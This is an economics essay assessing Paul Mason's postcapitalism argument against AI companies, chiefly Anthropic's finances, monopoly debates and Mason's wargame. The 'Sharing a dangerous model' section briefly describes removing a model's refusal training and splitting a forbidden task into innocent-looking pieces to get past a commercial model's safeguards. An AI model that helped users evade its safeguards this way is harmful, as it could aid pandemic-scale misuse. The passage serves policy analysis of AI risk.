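The 2015 book does set out two alternatives, which Boffy's Blog summarises as postcapitalism or a system that stabilises as "cognitive capitalism", some Marxists' name for an economy in which firms profit mainly from knowledge. But the stable alternative in the book was milder. Beer quotes Mason describing it as "a new mix of firms, markets and networked collaboration", which sounds more like Google existing alongside Wikipedia than like ultra-monopoly.

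Elsewhere the book gave capitalism less chance of surviving. Prospect's *Paul Mason's guide to a post-capitalist future* quotes Mason's judgement that the new technologies were not compatible with capitalism in its present form "and maybe not in any form". In the passage reproduced as *Info-Goods Change Everything*, Mason wrote that monopolies dominate in the "equilibrium state" of an information economy, a phrase economists use for a situation that tends to persist. So he had grounds in 2015 for predicting lasting monopoly. He drew the opposite conclusion in the extract, and his 2018 outline in the Reina Sofía workbook still called monopoly pricing and rent-seeking "unsustainable". The newsletter treats this arrangement, which he had said couldn't last, as one of the two possible results.

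Mason's prediction is much harder to refute because he could claim to have foreseen either outcome, whether the monopolies survive or they fall and co-operatives spread. Each half of the forecast already had an example when he made it in 2015, Google for the monopolies and Wikipedia for the co-operatives.

Mason's claim that non-profit production appears where monopoly is defeated can still be tested. Apple lost its dominance of music sales to Spotify, and Facebook lost users' time to TikTok, but a non-profit didn't take over in either case. Mason could reply that the record companies kept their copyrights, so nobody had really defeated monopoly in music. Old books are a clearer test because their copyrights have expired. Volunteers at Project Gutenberg give away *Pride and Prejudice* as an ebook, so the price of the text has fallen to zero, as Mason predicts. But they are distributing an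 existing novel, and Jane Austen's publisher paid for the manuscript in 1812.

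## How Mason applies the argument to AI companies

By the time he wrote *Clear Bright Future* (2019), Mason was more concerned with what technology companies know than with what they charge. In *Governments are now controlling us through phone algorithms*, an extract from the book, he argues that corporations and governments can track people through their phones, predict their behaviour and influence it, and that people have no right even to know this is happening. Lower prices wouldn't help them, because companies can track users of a free service as closely as users of an expensive one.

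Mason defines an algorithm as a set of instructions that a person devises and writes down to solve a problem. At passport control, for instance, the instructions are to admit travellers whose fingerprints match the ones on file and to question the rest. For 200 years, he writes, industry has moved workers "to the side", where they watch machines do the work. He fears that people will step aside permanently once machines can give themselves instructions. He also fears that three decades of letting markets overrule democratic rights have prepared people to accept this. He wants humans to control intelligent machines and program them to serve human values. Otherwise, he expects the machines to serve the values of Putin, Trump and Xi.

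### From the bubble to the owners

In his October 2025 newsletter, Mason described AI as a bubble. Ten loss-making start-ups, most of them builders of the language models behind chatbots, had gained $1 trillion in value in a year. Much of the capital was moving in a circle. The chipmaker Nvidia was using its profits to buy from other technology companies and to invest in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and needs Nvidia's chips. If a chipmaker invests £100 million in a customer that spends it all on chips, the chipmaker's sales rise by £100 million, although nobody outside the circle has paid for anything. Mason added that some of the big cloud companies' revenue was monopoly rent, even though start-ups were undercutting their prices.

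Mason expected the bubble to burst if human-level AI did not arrive, or arrived without the promised productivity gains. The model builders would go bankrupt and the cloud companies would lose their business. Governments already deep in debt would be unable to rescue investors.

A year later, some of the money was still circulating between AI companies and their suppliers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pay at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI for computing, and Amazon and Google had invested in it. But Anthropic also had many customers outside this group. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), an article on its share prospectus, reports revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026, about 80 per cent of it from businesses that pay by usage.

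In November 2025 Mason wrote that the owners of AI will have more influence over society than "any monopolist or dictator in the past 200 years" well before it can out-think people. He also cited the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who argue that wages would collapse if AI could handle tasks of any complexity while humans could not.

Some of the evidence supports Mason. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders would hold a single share carrying 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. However, a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the directors, which makes the comparison with dictators such as Stalin a stretch. Economists still share the underlying worry. Jean-Paul Carvalho of Oxford argues that, without measures such as competition policy, AI could produce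 more inequality than anything so far, and might not produce a boom in growth.

In *Will AI destroy capitalism?*, published in The New World in early 2026, Mason considered a scenario from the consultancy Citrini Research in which AI puts office workers out of a job and ruins businesses that rely on their customers' ignorance. For example, a credit card company may profit from people who don't know that a cheaper card exists, and an AI assistant that checks every card would end that. Mason thought the forecast was right about the process, if not the speed, and he was encouraged that enthusiasts were swapping their AI inventions for free. But in Citrini's scenario the AI companies keep their own monopoly profits. Mason concluded, "I genuinely do not know where it leads, or how fast."

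### A monopoly of all information

Mason was much surer in *Will AI kill capitalism?*, his column of 24 November 2026. Anthropic had just gone public at a value close to $2 trillion. He called its business model an attempt to monopolise all the information humanity has ever produced and all present and future data about human behaviour. He compared AI's pioneers with early industrialists who, he said, thought it immoral to leave any of God's coal in the ground. He asked why a few rent-collecting companies should own information when it has become the basis of wealth. He suggested that society could reward the inventors with profit and "even privilege", and share out what they had made.

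Mason opens the column by reporting that Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility expects AI to raise productivity by at most 0.8 per cent over ten years. The office also considers a case in which wages fall from 40 to 20 per cent of national income by 2075. Anthropic's most extreme scenario for the United States has growth of 15 per cent and unemployment of 11 per cent by 2030. Mason writes that in all of the company's success scenarios, vast rents would flow to America from the rest of the G7. He says people in the industry compare this to the silver that poured out of South America in the sixteenth century.

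If a London law firm replaces ten trainees with Claude, some of the money it used to pay in British wages goes to Anthropic in San Francisco. Only part of that payment is rent, because Anthropic has costs to cover, and the rent lasts only while the firm has no cheaper substitute.

Anthropic can't monopolize the world's information. Claude learned from Wikipedia, which is still available to everyone else, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anthropic can keep private only the finished model and the record of what its users ask.

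Mason's usual remedy of weakening intellectual property would do little to make Anthropic's model available to others. People who buy a song receive the file, so the law has to stop them from copying it. Claude's users receive only its answers, while the model stays on computers that Anthropic controls. Abolishing copyright might even help the company, which agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A government that wanted to share the model would have to make Anthropic hand it over.

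### The wargame

Mason complains that economists' scenarios leave out the struggle over who gets the gains, so he built a wargame to simulate it. The game has five factions in Britain: the state, the workers, established companies such as Tesco and the high-street banks, the American AI giants, and China, which wants to flood Europe with cheap goods and open-source AI. Over six electoral cycles up to 2060, they can try to coexist or make drastic moves, such as a mass strike, a ban on Chinese software or a ban on corporate ownership of AI. They remember what failed before and can bear grudges. If support for democratic, centrist government falls below 40 per cent of the electorate, the state must back either domestic companies or the American giants against the other to avoid bankruptcy, because the fall in wages has left it dependent on corporation tax.

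Mason played the game with people and also ran it tens of thousands of times as a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation with different random values to see how often each result occurs. However he changed the starting values, he never got a stable capitalism by 2060. Where the state stayed democratic, it almost always joined British business and workers in resisting the American companies, and accepted second-rate AI and lower productivity as a result. In many runs, Britain became postcapitalist.

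We can learn very little about Britain from the number of runs, since every run followed the rules Mason wrote. Suppose the rules gave capitalism a 50 per cent chance of breaking down permanently in each electoral cycle. It would survive all six cycles in about 1.6 per cent of runs (0.5⁶). With a 10 per cent chance, it would survive in 53 per cent. Running the game 50,000 times would measure either survival rate very precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the real chance of breakdown is 50 per cent or 10. If stability never appears whatever the starting values, the most likely explanation is that the rules make it almost impossible.

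The result also depends on what counts as stable. Between 1914 and 1948, a period as long as the one in the game, Britain went through two world wars, a general strike and a depression, and was still capitalist at the end.

Mason doesn't appear to have published the rules or the code, so other people can't change a rule and see whether the result still holds. Strange Loop Canon's *World 2030*, a simulation of the American economy with nine groups, lists its starting figures and main rules. One rule sets digital products at 5 per cent of what consumers buy and physical goods and services at 95 per cent. In the simulation, digital prices fall by 4 to 5 per cent a year while other prices rise by about 3 per cent. Overall inflation is therefore about 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 4.5, or 2.6 per cent, and readers can see how much of it comes from physical goods and services. This is awkward for Mason's argument,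 because cheap information would also have to bring down the price of housing and nursing.

*Infinite Potential*, by Sytsma (2026) of the American research organisation RAND, uses games for a more modest purpose. It draws on 26 of them to set out what participants thought governments would need to cope with severe economic disruption from AI. Mason's game is more convincing when read this way. It identifies a choice that a British government may well face, between paying American companies and making do with worse AI, though it can't show that capitalism will end by 2060.

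### What an answer costs

The main part of an AI model is its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The weights are non-rival, since anyone who has the file can copy it very cheaply. But each answer the model produces uses electricity and time on expensive chips. This computing is rival, because a chip that is busy with one person's question has less capacity for the next.

Kahn reports from Anthropic's accounts that serving customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents of every dollar of revenue. Copying the 99p song, by comparison, cost about 1p. Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion, or 60 cents of every dollar, on computing for research and future models. If competition pushed its prices down to the cost of serving customers, it would lose about 85 per cent of its revenue and have nothing left to pay for the next model. Romer's disk-drive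 maker had the same problem, but it could keep selling one design for years.

So far, Anthropic has spent most of that 85 per cent on research and other costs, so little of it looks like monopoly rent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17 billion. The company mainly blamed the price of computing it had bought on short contracts. Its net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that convert into shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains an earlier loss of about $80 billion in the same way, and reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year.

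Investors evidently expect much more, since a value of $2 trillion is almost 30 times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. They may be disappointed, because Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, according to Nolan, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years' revenue at the same rate. Many of its customers can also leave with little or no notice.

Discounts and price cuts on new models cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and Nolan suggests that competition from cheaper rivals may be the reason. But customers bought so much more that revenue still rose by 47 per cent.

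### Whether the monopoly can last

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that AI is not a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. AI looks like one because training a model is expensive and producing each answer is cheap, but they argue that competitors can build a nearly equal model some months later for far less. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported training a better model, V3, for just over $5 million, though that figure excludes the cost of the research behind it.

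V3 is an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek published its weights so others could run and adapt it. A leading company can therefore charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can do yet. Goldstein and Salib also note that OpenAI charged $10 to process a million tokens, or pieces of words, with its o3 model, and $1.25 with the more capable GPT-5, which it released in August 2025.

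DeepSeek resembles the rival who copies the song and sells it for less, except that DeepSeek has to train its own model. Mason's theory explains this part of the AI market well. But Anthropic's sales show that many businesses will pay a great deal to have the best model a few months early. And much of the cheap AI comes from Chinese companies rather than from volunteers like those who write Wikipedia. Mason's game includes a card that bans Chinese software, and a British government that played it would probably increase the rent Britain pays to America.

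One part of the case against natural monopoly quickly became outdated. Goldstein and Salib describe a market in which spending $1 billion on training and $5 billion on running models brings in more than $10 billion. But in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent four times as much on computing for research as on serving customers. A newcomer would find it hard to raise that much money, although the leaders' heavy spending doesn't protect them from followers that offer free models.

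They also doubt that AI has a strong network effect. Models now improve largely by practising on problems with checkable answers, so a company gains less from having more users to learn from. If so, data about people's behaviour matter less to an AI company's lead than Mason supposes.

Goldstein and Salib add that some market power may be good. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt to argue that companies invest in new models because they hope to earn high prices for a while, so a regulator who forced prices down could make AI worse and more expensive. This is Romer's argument for pricing above marginal cost. It doesn't justify a permanent monopoly, since Arrow showed that a monopolist safe from competitors gains less from inventing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic doesn't consider itself safe from competitors, and warns investors that it will lose to them unless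 its AI can help build better AI.

Mason's worry about power might remain even with competition. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies have no monopoly and very thin profit margins but are still immensely powerful.

Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, sees the monopoly in cloud computing instead. *Can we escape AI slavery?* (Varoufakis, 2026) agrees that selling access to models offers no lasting profit, because DeepSeek gave away something as good as ChatGPT. But it argues that economies of scale have left a handful of cloud companies in control of the computing that every AI start-up needs, just as a city has one water company because a second set of pipes would be wasteful. Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, so both arguments could be right. Anthropic's huge payments to its suppliers support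 Varoufakis's argument, although Anthropic buys from several competing companies, and a household can't do that with water.

Varoufakis also expects AI assistants to know their users so well that switching would feel like a divorce. Shops would use the same knowledge to charge each customer the most they will pay, and he says the grocery company Instacart already helps retailers do this. Mason had imagined an assistant that finds the customer a cheaper credit card. The same technology could do either job, depending on whether the customer or the seller controls it.

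In February 2026 Varoufakis wrote that companies selling AI as an ordinary product would have to find another way to make money or perish. Anthropic's quarterly revenue then reached twelve times its level of a year earlier, mostly from selling AI that way. Its business customers can easily leave, so they show little sign of the dependence he describes. But people may become more attached to an AI companion than a company does to a supplier.

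### Sharing a dangerous model

Mason begins his November 2025 column with Anthropic's disclosure that criminals linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in a cyberattack on banks, chemical companies and technology firms. He later sets aside "the issues of risk, criminality and safety" and says the policy challenge beyond them is to manage the transition in an orderly way.

Those issues are hard to separate from a plan to share AI. Anthropic could detect the attackers and close their accounts because they were using Claude through its service. If they had downloaded the weights and run them on their own machines, nobody could have cut them off. A government that publishes a model also can't take it back when someone discovers a dangerous use for it.

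The worst case is a pandemic. Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, thinks AI could probably already help cause one. One way is for someone to use an open model after removing its training to refuse harmful requests. Users can also trick a commercial model by splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces, and a legitimate laboratory that uses AI to run more experiments could accidentally let a pathogen escape. Keeping model weights secret therefore removes only some of the danger.

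In 2019 Mason wanted humans to control intelligent machines. Publishing a model takes control away from its owners without giving it to anyone else. A public body could run the model and charge only what each answer costs to produce, which would achieve much of what Arrow wanted without releasing the weights. That body would hold the power Mason fears in private hands, but voters would have some say over it.

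A government could also share the income from a model and let the company keep the model itself. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and others have proposed that the public own up to 50 per cent of the leading AI companies, to start a wealth fund for all citizens, according to a July 2026 New Statesman article. Britain has no comparable companies to take a share of. In April its government launched a £500 million fund for British AI start-ups, less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on research computing in six months.
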